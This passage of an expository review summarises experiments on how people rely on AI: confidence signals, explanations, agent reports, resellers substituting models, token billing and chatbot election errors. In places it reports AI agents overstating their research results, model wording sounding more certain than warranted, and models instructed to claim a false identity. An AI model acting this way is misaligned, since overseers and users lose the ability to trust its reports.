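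Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out an effect of more than about 4 cents. But errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, so such errors may affect opinions without greatly changing what people will pay.

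Averaging bids over all the new diagrams could also hide sensible behaviour. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid less for those and more for hard ones, which might leave her average bid unchanged. Comparing her bids for easy and hard diagrams would show whether she had learned where the tool was weak.

Among participants who had seen five errors, only those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs replication. One possible explanation is that people who know little about AI have less reason to expect it to fail in unusual ways.

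### Using AI for tasks that need no help

People can also use an AI that is almost always right even when using it isn't worth the trouble. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants on tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available on the same page.

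When participants could choose, they used the chatbot on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the second group stated preferences rather than predicting their own behaviour. The chat box was also directly below the answer box, which may have tempted people who would not have opened a separate program. Using the chatbot included asking it to check an answer, which is consultation rather than delegation.

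People's clearest mistake was overestimating how much time AI would save. In the second study, they expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task, but those assigned to use it finished only 7.5 seconds faster than those who worked alone. People predicted their unaided time well, but expected to need 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

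People assigned to use the chatbot still reported less mental effort than those who worked alone, although the reduction was smaller than people had predicted. Wrong or careless answers, which the researchers discarded before comparing times, were also about half as common with AI (2.3%) as without it (4.7%). A participant who cared more about effort or accuracy than about a few seconds may have been right to use the chatbot.

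In the third study, participants first did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI on two more. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, so a little experience with AI did not correct the mistake about speed. Convenience may explain some of the difference in use, since they had already learned to use the chat box. The study did not test whether the habit lasted beyond the session.

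Participants rightly used AI more often on the harder versions (57%) than on the easier ones (38%), but they underestimated how long it takes to ask for help.

### What higher stakes should change

The delegation rule can favor giving important decisions to an AI, although many people think they should stay with a human. In the drafting example, the good AI's advantage over the best lawyer is worth only $10 on a $300 draft, less than the $20 cost of using and checking it. On a $3,000 draft, the same advantage is worth $100, so she should delegate as long as using and checking the AI costs less than that.

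However, higher stakes are a good reason for a user to do the work herself if the AI occasionally makes ruinous mistakes that she would never make. We can't tell from her refusal alone whether a user who won't use AI for important work is thinking of such mistakes or simply feels that serious matters require a person.

Experiments seldom put much at risk. In the admissions study, people who refused the model gave up about 40 cents on average. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) came closer to serious stakes by asking 166 people to imagine they were patients while they watched a technician scan for a blood clot. In some versions the technician made a mistake, which was always corrected with the help of either an AI or reference material. The researchers compared the results with those from 157 people in a similar study of academic advice, where a mistake would matter less.

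Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the human expert in both settings, with no systematic difference in the size of the effect. Trust in the AI hardly depended on how well the expert had done. The settings differed mainly in how people viewed different ways of using AI. In the medical study, people rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help.

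This is weak evidence about stakes, because medicine differs from academic advice in many other ways and nobody's health was at risk. The AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether people forgive an AI less readily when the stakes are higher. A better test would keep the task and the AI's error rate the same and vary only how much participants lose when the AI is wrong.

### Results pooled across many experiments

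Two reviews combine the results of many such experiments. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans.

This pattern fits the preference for algorithms when estimating weights, where the answer does not depend on who is asking, and earlier studies reviewed by Logg and colleagues, in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Perceived capability can also explain why seeing a model's errors puts people off. It does not easily explain why some of Dietvorst and Bharti's participants kept their own forecasts while accepting that the algorithm was better on average. Preferring humans is not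 always under-reliance on algorithms, because a friend may be better at choosing a joke.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions.

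In the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues, an example of the second case, people who could delegate did slightly worse than the AI alone. Anthis and colleagues argue that such shortfalls arise partly because people respond badly to errors. When the AI is the better partner, a person can improve the result only by overruling it in the right cases, and every wrong intervention makes the result worse. Asking a person to approve each of a strong AI's decisions can therefore make those decisions worse, though it may still be worthwhile for accountability or other reasons.

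### What newer systems change

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to mid-2023, before more recent and capable language models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks should fall into the group where adding a person lowered performance. The average result could therefore get worse even if people become no worse at using AI. The change is harder to predict for creative work, where people and AI together did better, because newer systems can produce much more of the final work on their own.

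The time losses on simple tasks depend heavily on the chatbot that Yu and colleagues used. More than 40% of participants' prompts were direct copies of the instructions. An assistant that could already see the page would remove most of that work, and might make people's optimistic predictions roughly correct.

Dietvorst suggests in the Chicago Booth article that people may give machine-learning systems more credit than fixed formulas with the same record, because they expect these systems to learn and become nearly perfect. He had not tested this. If he is right, users would show less algorithm aversion toward such systems, but they might also keep relying on a poor one in the hope that it will improve.

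Even the best possible forecast of an unpredictable outcome, such as next year's sales or a patient's recovery, will usually be somewhat wrong, so a user who cares most about being exactly right may still prefer her own guess to the AI's.

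## Experiments on the reliability signals an AI gives

An AI system can show users clues about whether a particular answer is right, such as a confidence score, an explanation or the phrase "I am not sure". In Gans's model, such clues are valuable if they reveal which answers to trust. But a clue can make users follow the AI more often, or less often, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

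### Sorting answers or only moving reliance

Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions. A user working alone is right half the time, whether or not the AI is right. The table compares two additions to the AI's answers. Each leads her to delegate 70 questions instead of 50.

| What the AI shows | Questions delegated | AI right on these | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50 | 35 | 60 |
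| Answer in more persuasive wording | 70 | 49 | 64 |
| Answer with a warning when it is doubtful | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The persuasive wording helps only because the AI is better than she is on average. With a worse AI, it would lower her score. It also can't raise her score above 70, which is what she would get by delegating every question. The warning can raise her score above 70 because she answers 15 of the 30 questions she keeps correctly, and the AI would answer only 10 of them correctly.

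A researcher therefore needs to count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Experiments that do so have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. The interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Stated accuracy and numerical confidence

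A stated accuracy, such as "right 80% of the time", can help a user decide whether to use an assistant, or which one to use, but not which answers to accept, because it is the same for every answer. People may also respond to the mere presence of a number. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on detecting deception in which any stated accuracy made people rely on the AI more. Even a figure of 50% had this effect, though random guessing would do as well on a yes-or-no question.

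A confidence score varies from answer to answer, so it can help people tell which ones are more likely to be right. If the scores are well calibrated, the AI is right on about nine in ten of the answers it scores at 90%. Cao and colleagues asked people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin images showed cancer, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right on 12 of them. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the AI's raw score and one saw a calibrated percentage. A fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency, such as "nine in ten similar cases" instead of "90%".

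The calibrated percentage brought no significant benefit over the raw score, but calibration had only reduced the average gap between the AI's scores and its accuracy from 11 percentage points to 6, a difference people could hardly notice over 15 images. The frequency format helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick to their first opinion. The AI was wrong on only three images, so the findings about wrong advice depend heavily on those three.

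Participants tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer, which is sensible because a missed cancer does far more harm. Someone who rejects a "harmless" verdict given with 80% confidence may understand the number and still want a doctor to look.

### Adjusting the signal to the user's trust

People's reactions to a confidence score also depend on how the AI has done so far. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave doctors 30 cases to diagnose. For each case, a doctor made her own diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence score, and could then change her diagnosis. She then learned the right answer and rated her trust in the AI from 0 to 10. On their own, doctors were right 74% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time.

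When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A doctor who knew that the AI's scores were accurate would have had little reason to let her trust affect her decisions. She could have followed the AI whenever they disagreed and its score was higher than her own chance of being right. The researchers had calibrated the scores perfectly, but the doctors could learn this only from experience, so it was reasonable for experience to affect their decisions somewhat.

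Srinivasan and Thomason showed users reasons why the AI's answer might be right when their trust in it was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

Those are the best results from several experiments, with only 20 or 30 people in each group. They suggest that an explanation may be useful even if it does not reveal which answers are wrong, as long as it pushes people away from the mistake they are currently more likely to make. The method would be harder to use in a product, because the researchers couldn't predict people's trust well enough from their behaviour and had to ask about it after every question. A supplier that charges for each use would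 also have a financial reason to show only the reassuring explanations.

### Hedged wording and long answers

Most chat assistants do not display a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well users do this. Across the experiments, 301 participants read a language model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

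In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained much more information about their own reliability than people could get from the text.

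People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone who knew how well these models usually did could easily have guessed too high. The comparison of right and wrong answers is not affected, because it does not depend on how high people's estimates are overall.

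In a second experiment, the explanations expressed high, medium or low confidence and came in three lengths. People's estimates depended on the wording and were lower after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations also raised people's estimates but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time after a long explanation and 57% of the time with no explanation.

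Developers may have encouraged such explanations without meaning to. They train many models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason a model's wording can sound more certain than its internal confidence warrants.

When the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI's wording happened to match its internal confidence, people were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data, so the result doesn't show how people would treat an assistant whose wording always matched. People might respond more strongly once they learned that its expressions of doubt were usually justified.

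### Explanations and agreement

An explanation could help a user find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, or it could just make the answer more convincing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Every participant saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. Some saw written explanations.

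| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with both additions were right about 5 percentage points more often than people with neither, and they followed the AI about 9 points more often. On a two-way choice with an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it 9 points more often, in randomly chosen cases, would raise accuracy by about 4.6 points. The additions therefore did little except make the AI more persuasive.

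All four groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. Participants overruled it in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those. Compared with an ideal user, most participants relied on the AI too little, and the additions helped by increasing their reliance. The additions would have done harm if participants had been better than the AI at judging prices.

Showing people the separate verdicts made a difference only when the verdicts agreed with each other. For those cars, it raised how often people followed right advice from 71% to 80%, and how often they followed wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

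Participants may have been reasonable to find agreement reassuring. Two assessments that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, and participants never learned the right answers, so they could not discover that this case was an exception. They also earned a fixed fee, so they had little reason to examine each car. However, all the verdicts came from the same model, so the verdicts could share the same mistakes. A buyer who treats them as two independent opinions will be too confident, even if agreement is some evidence of accuracy.

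The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This might avoid false reassurance at first, but users who learned the rule would take a missing conflict notice to mean that the verdicts agreed. The notice would also need to include how often the AI is wrong when its verdicts conflict, since people who saw only the conflict ignored it.

### Accepting wrong answers, and learning to catch them

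In the car experiment, people followed most of the wrong advice they received. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that people followed wrong advice at even higher rates when they could choose whether to ask the AI. The first study gave 359 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone. Others could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

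People who could use the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. Access raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

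Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The figure of 80% overstates how many errors this caused. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer would probably have made a mistake anyway, because Shaw and Nave chose tempting wrong answers and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to the AI raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51%. Participants could not see that the AI was unusually unreliable, and a real chatbot that solved most such puzzles would deserve more trust. Their clearer mistake was failing to check answers they could have verified with simple arithmetic.

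In the third study, feedback combined with rewards helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, unlike the explanations in the car experiment. Some of the 450 participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. When they consulted the AI, they followed 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% among participants without feedback or rewards. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%.

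The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money. People's accuracy without the AI rose from 42% to 64%, so both probably made them work harder. The AI's errors also occurred at random, so people could learn that it made mistakes but not where to expect them. Practice might help more with an assistant that consistently fails at particular things, such as noticing that a contract lacks a sentence. But practice might also lead people to reject too much of the assistant's work if the practice cases contained more errors than it makes in ordinary use.

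Even with feedback and rewards, people accepted most of the wrong answers. They were more likely to accept them if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a reasoning test.

### When honest doubt puts users off

These results are good evidence for showing uncertainty, since users can learn things from an honest warning that they would miss in a fluent explanation. The main difficulty is that the AI may still be better than the user on the answers it is least sure of. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on a difficult type of clause, and a junior lawyer is right 50% of the time. If an accurate "I am not sure" leads her to decide alone, her accuracy on those clauses will be 10 percentage points lower than if she had accepted the AI's answers.

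In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated whether an AI's answer to a multiple-choice question was right, then gave their own. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. They overruled it on questions where it was unusually inaccurate, but they were right even less often than it was (33% against 39%). When the AI's wording matched its confidence, participants judged its answers more accurately, but their own answers did not improve.

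A supplier could reduce this problem by comparing the AI with the user's alternatives. For example, it might tell users that the AI is right on 60% of such clauses and junior lawyers on 50%. A warning is also more useful if the user can get help. Suppose a right answer is worth $300 and a specialist who is right 90% of the time charges $60. Consulting the specialist instead of accepting the AI's answer gains $30 on average if the AI is 60% likely to be right, but loses $30 if the AI is 80% likely to be right. The lawyer can therefore use a confidence score to decide when to pay for the specialist, even if she should never overrule the AI herself.

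Showing uncertainty doesn't always reduce use. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers could use it on seven working days over two weeks. One group saw a single estimate for the week, and another saw a separate estimate for each day. A third saw a range from a bad week to a good one. A fourth saw the same range, described as what an average driver would earn.

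Before using the tool, drivers who saw the plain range trusted it most, at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Drivers who saw the single estimate and those who saw the range with hedged wording averaged about 3.4. But in the researchers' model, drivers who saw the hedged range had a 59% chance of continuing to rely on the tool after a day of seemingly disappointing earnings, compared with 32% for those who saw the single estimate. Drivers who had expected an exact figure may have seen a bad day as proof that the tool was broken.

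However, daily estimates without a range did just as well, at about 60%, so drivers may have valued extra detail more than honesty about uncertainty. Each group had only about a dozen drivers, 18 of the 51 dropped out before the end, and the researchers counted a missed survey as a sign that a driver had stopped relying on the tool. They also did not test whether following the schedule raised earnings, so it is unclear whether the drivers who kept using it were right to.

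Ranges can also mislead in ways that averages don't. Three of the drivers interviewed said they paid attention to the optimistic end of the range. One of them still lost trust in the tool, largely because he thought the pessimistic end was too low to believe.

### Reports from agents

When an AI agent works for hours or days, the user's main reliability signal may be the report the agent writes at the end. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training AI models that was as good as a recent human one the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' reports overstated these results. The test used only one human invention for comparison, so it does not show how often agents' reports are misleading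 in general.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of the projects a company gives it. It reports success after 95% of its real successes, but also after 60% of its failures. When it reports success, a manager should put the chance that the project succeeded at about 40%, only a little above the 30% she started with. A report of failure lowers that chance to 5%, so it is much more informative. If she reruns one key result, and this exposes three quarters of the false reports of success, a report of success that passes the check is right about 73% of the time.

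Checking an AI's work requires access to it and often expertise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days on each of two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the human researchers rejected both resulting papers. A manager who had never studied the questions might have taken the working code as a sign of success.

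Having another AI check the work may not be enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that users cannot trust an automated reviewer of agents' papers in isolation. Reviews that also considered the material behind the papers revealed three kinds of failure. A user who wants to rely on an agent's report should therefore also ask for the code, data and records, and choose a few claims to check herself.

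An agent could also report how uncertain its findings are. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether agents do this when they report experimental results. In a passage quoted in Clark's newsletter, they argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference". The problem grows when one agent passes its results to another. If each of five steps in a project is 90% likely to be right, and the final result needs all of them, that result is only 59% likely to be right. Leaving out the doubts about each step would make the final number look much more reliable than it is.

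## Audits of the AI systems on sale

A user can learn how far to trust a model's answers, confidence scores and reports, but this won't help her if a different model answers her next request. In the experiments, researchers controlled which system each participant used, whereas an auditor in a real market has to buy access like any other customer and work out which system she has been sold.

### Resellers that may not supply the named model

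Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Official APIs can be expensive, and some are closed to customers in countries such as China and Russia. Unofficial resellers offer a way to avoid both problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They started from 92 research projects at two major conferences that used a model through an API, and found that 21 of these, including work by AI researchers, had used a reseller.

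Customers could find out little about the sellers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues closely examined three resellers, A, E and H, in late 2025. They tested eight models from each, or 24 endpoints in all, and sent the same questions to the official services. They also used a fingerprinting method, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with answers from known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the best match was not the advertised model. These included five of reseller A's eight models, four of H's and two of E's.

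| Model advertised | Reseller | Best fingerprint match | Accuracy compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E and H | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 37% instead of 83.82% on medical questions |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | 39 points lower on competition mathematics |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 to 8 points lower on competition mathematics |
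| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | No marked drop |

### Different behaviour and proof of substitution

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between showing that a service behaves differently and showing that it runs another model. A low score shows that a reseller did not reproduce the official service, but not why. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence, though not proof, that the reseller substituted a model. The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" only when they have such a match, and even then they do not claim that the seller intended to deceive.

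Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy, yet it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. It also scored 40 to 43 points lower on legal questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the real model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were almost identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or software that mishandled the researchers' settings in the same way. In any of these cases, customers would have received much worse answers than the model's name implied.

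The GPT-5 result is puzzling in the opposite direction. The scores on competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5's, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. The fingerprint test may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to a cheaper one. In four of the 11 failures, the match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which would not obviously cut costs. For example, a service sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.

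Chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When the researchers tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 checks of honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the trial covered only six services, and real resellers may alter answers in ways it did not test.

These hidden changes can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance. A clinic that buys Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller and trusts it because of the model's official score would rely on it too much. A researcher who tested the reseller's version and saw it fail most medical questions might advise people against the official model, which was right 84% of the time.

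Zhang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, and conclude that price is not even a weak sign of quality. Their sample of 24 endpoints from three sellers is too small to establish that. Their estimate is consistent with a service at twice the official price losing about 6 points less accuracy than one at the official price, or 3 points more.

All of these sellers are unofficial and break the official providers' terms by reselling access. The results are not evidence about services bought directly from a developer or through a cloud company it has authorised.

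### How an auditor checks which model is answering

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a seller can usually defeat this check by secretly instructing the model to claim another identity. Models also gave unreliable answers about their own size.

An auditor can instead compare test scores, but some tests show little difference between models. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that matched what one reseller was selling as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on a set of difficult science questions and 14.4% on competition mathematics, while Qwen scored 42.9% and 3.3%. Only a customer who tried the mathematics would have had much chance of noticing the swap. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to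 the real model.

Other methods try to identify the model from how its answers are written. In earlier work, software trained on samples of text could tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing when the seller replaced the advertised model with a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The customer may lose little from such a copy, but she still doesn't get what she paid for.

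A seller can make detection harder by substituting only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a method in October 2026 that is designed for this case. The auditor sends about 200 requests to the service and keeps the answers. She then runs the advertised model on her own computer and calculates how probable that model would have found each word of each answer. Improbable words are surprising, and each answer gets a score:

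*score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation*

An answer that the advertised model wrote should score near zero, while one from another model will often score much higher.

Honest sellers also run the same model with different settings. One may allow more randomness in the choice of words, which makes all its answers more surprising. The method adjusts for this by finding the level of randomness at which the batch's scores centre on zero, then counting the answers that still score above 3. The auditor sets the limit on that count by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one test the limit was seven answers in 200. A seller that used another model for one request in ten would supply about 20 such answers in a batch that size, and the audit would catch it if enough of them scored above 3 to push the count over the limit.

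Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 ordinary endpoints from independent companies that serve two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits of any endpoint, and in under 1% for most endpoints. To measure detection, they simulated dishonest sellers by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows how often the method detected the substitution when another model answered one in ten requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B.

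| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same series | 83% | 99% |
| Previous version, run by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |

Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. When the researchers held two older methods to the same range of legitimate settings, neither detected any of the one-in-ten substitutions it was tested on.

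The results are also somewhat reassuring about ordinary sellers. Mei and colleagues classified the 26 endpoints as honest based on the companies' advertising and a short check of the endpoints' settings, so they did not know for certain. But if any endpoint had been sending one request in ten to another company's model, nearly every audit of it should have raised an alarm. The endpoints could still have been using a previous version of the model undetected.

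An alarm does not prove fraud either. The method flagged one seller in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, apparently because the seller adds its own instructions to each request. The seller openly documents this practice.

The main limitation is that the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. Outsiders cannot get copies of GPT-5 or Gemini, and customers often buy access to models like these from resellers. Cai and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could certify which model produced an answer. Such hardware would give honest sellers the cheap proof of quality that Grossman's disclosure argument requires, but only if they chose to install it.

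### Paying by the token

A customer who receives the right model can still pay too much for it. Most API providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces as one unit. The customer sees the text but has to trust the provider's count of the tokens.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* explains how a provider that charges by the token could overcharge users. Suppose a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge without changing the answer. Competition may make the problem worse. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a dishonest one could advertise $8 and report 25% more tokens. It would earn the same amount for the same text while appearing 20% cheaper.

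One remedy is to make providers reveal the probability of each token they report, so that customers can challenge implausible ones. The researchers proved that finding the longest plausible division of a text into tokens is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can still overcharge with a shorter division. A simple procedure that splits a few tokens and checks whether the result is still plausible allowed overcharges of up to 11.2% with one small model. That figure fell to 1.8% or 0.28% when the model's settings excluded more of the unlikely tokens. The procedure worked only at settings that make a model's choice of words unusually random, such as those people use for creative writing.

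The researchers propose charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight letters however it is split into tokens, so a provider gains nothing by misreporting the tokens. They prove that if every character has the same price and the charges add up, this is the only rule that removes the incentive. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall. It would make less profit on text that breaks into many short tokens, because its costs depend on the number of tokens.

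Charging by the character would not stop a provider from using a cheaper model or encouraging the model to write longer answers. The charges would also be hard to check when the provider hides the reasoning that customers pay for. The study shows that providers have an incentive to overcharge and a workable way to do it, but it does not show that any provider overcharges in this way.

### Benchmarks that wear out

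Few buyers run audits. Most use public signals, most prominently benchmark scores, which can become less informative over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was long a standard test of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions.

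Suppose two models each solve 60% of the problems they have never seen, but one of them learned the answers to 30% of the test during training. That model will score 72% and the other 60%. A buyer who trusts the scores may pay more for the higher-scoring model, even though it is no better at new problems. Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because they penalise correct solutions that differ from the expected one.

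As a benchmark's questions spread, more weak models may score well on it, which would make a high score a less reliable sign of quality than it was in the laboratory market.

### What companies publish

Buyers could also look at how much a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41, down from an average of 58 in 2024. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 40.

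The fall overstates how much companies changed. The index added new indicators in 2025 and made several others stricter. It also included four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been just under 50, so they account for about half of the drop. But only 30% of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier, which is another sign of less openness.

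IBM scored 95, the highest of any company in the index's three editions. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Under Grossman's and Milgrom's arguments, buyers should treat such silence as bad news, yet Google and OpenAI have remained leading suppliers. Buyers may not care about a model's size if they can try the model itself. Companies may also be withholding such facts from competitors, in which case buyers can infer little about quality from their silence.

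The index measures disclosure, so a company could publish everything about a poor model and score well. Disclosure does make it easier for outside experts to find problems. But a lawyer choosing an AI assistant would find a test on contracts like hers far more useful.

### Differences that users would not notice

Popular assistants can differ greatly on a simple task without their users knowing. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported on a study of seven AI services in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

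About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from each service, about 7% of the other four services' answers had these problems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

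Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as errors will usually give a higher rate than counting only false or outdated statements.

A voter could check the answers, because election offices publish the rules. If she looked up ten, she would find at least three errors about 70% of the time with an assistant that gets a third of questions wrong, but only about 7% of the time with one that gets a tenth wrong. Ten checks would therefore be a fairly good test, but a voter willing to do them has little need for the assistant.

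Information from the supplier might not have helped her. Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms, and concluded that users were consistently directed to current information. A model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline, so these figures don't show how often the models answered correctly.

The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, but only 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker would notice the refusal, but might not realise that the same assistant would have answered in English.

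### What EU law requires providers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose different facts to different people.

| Who receives the information | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
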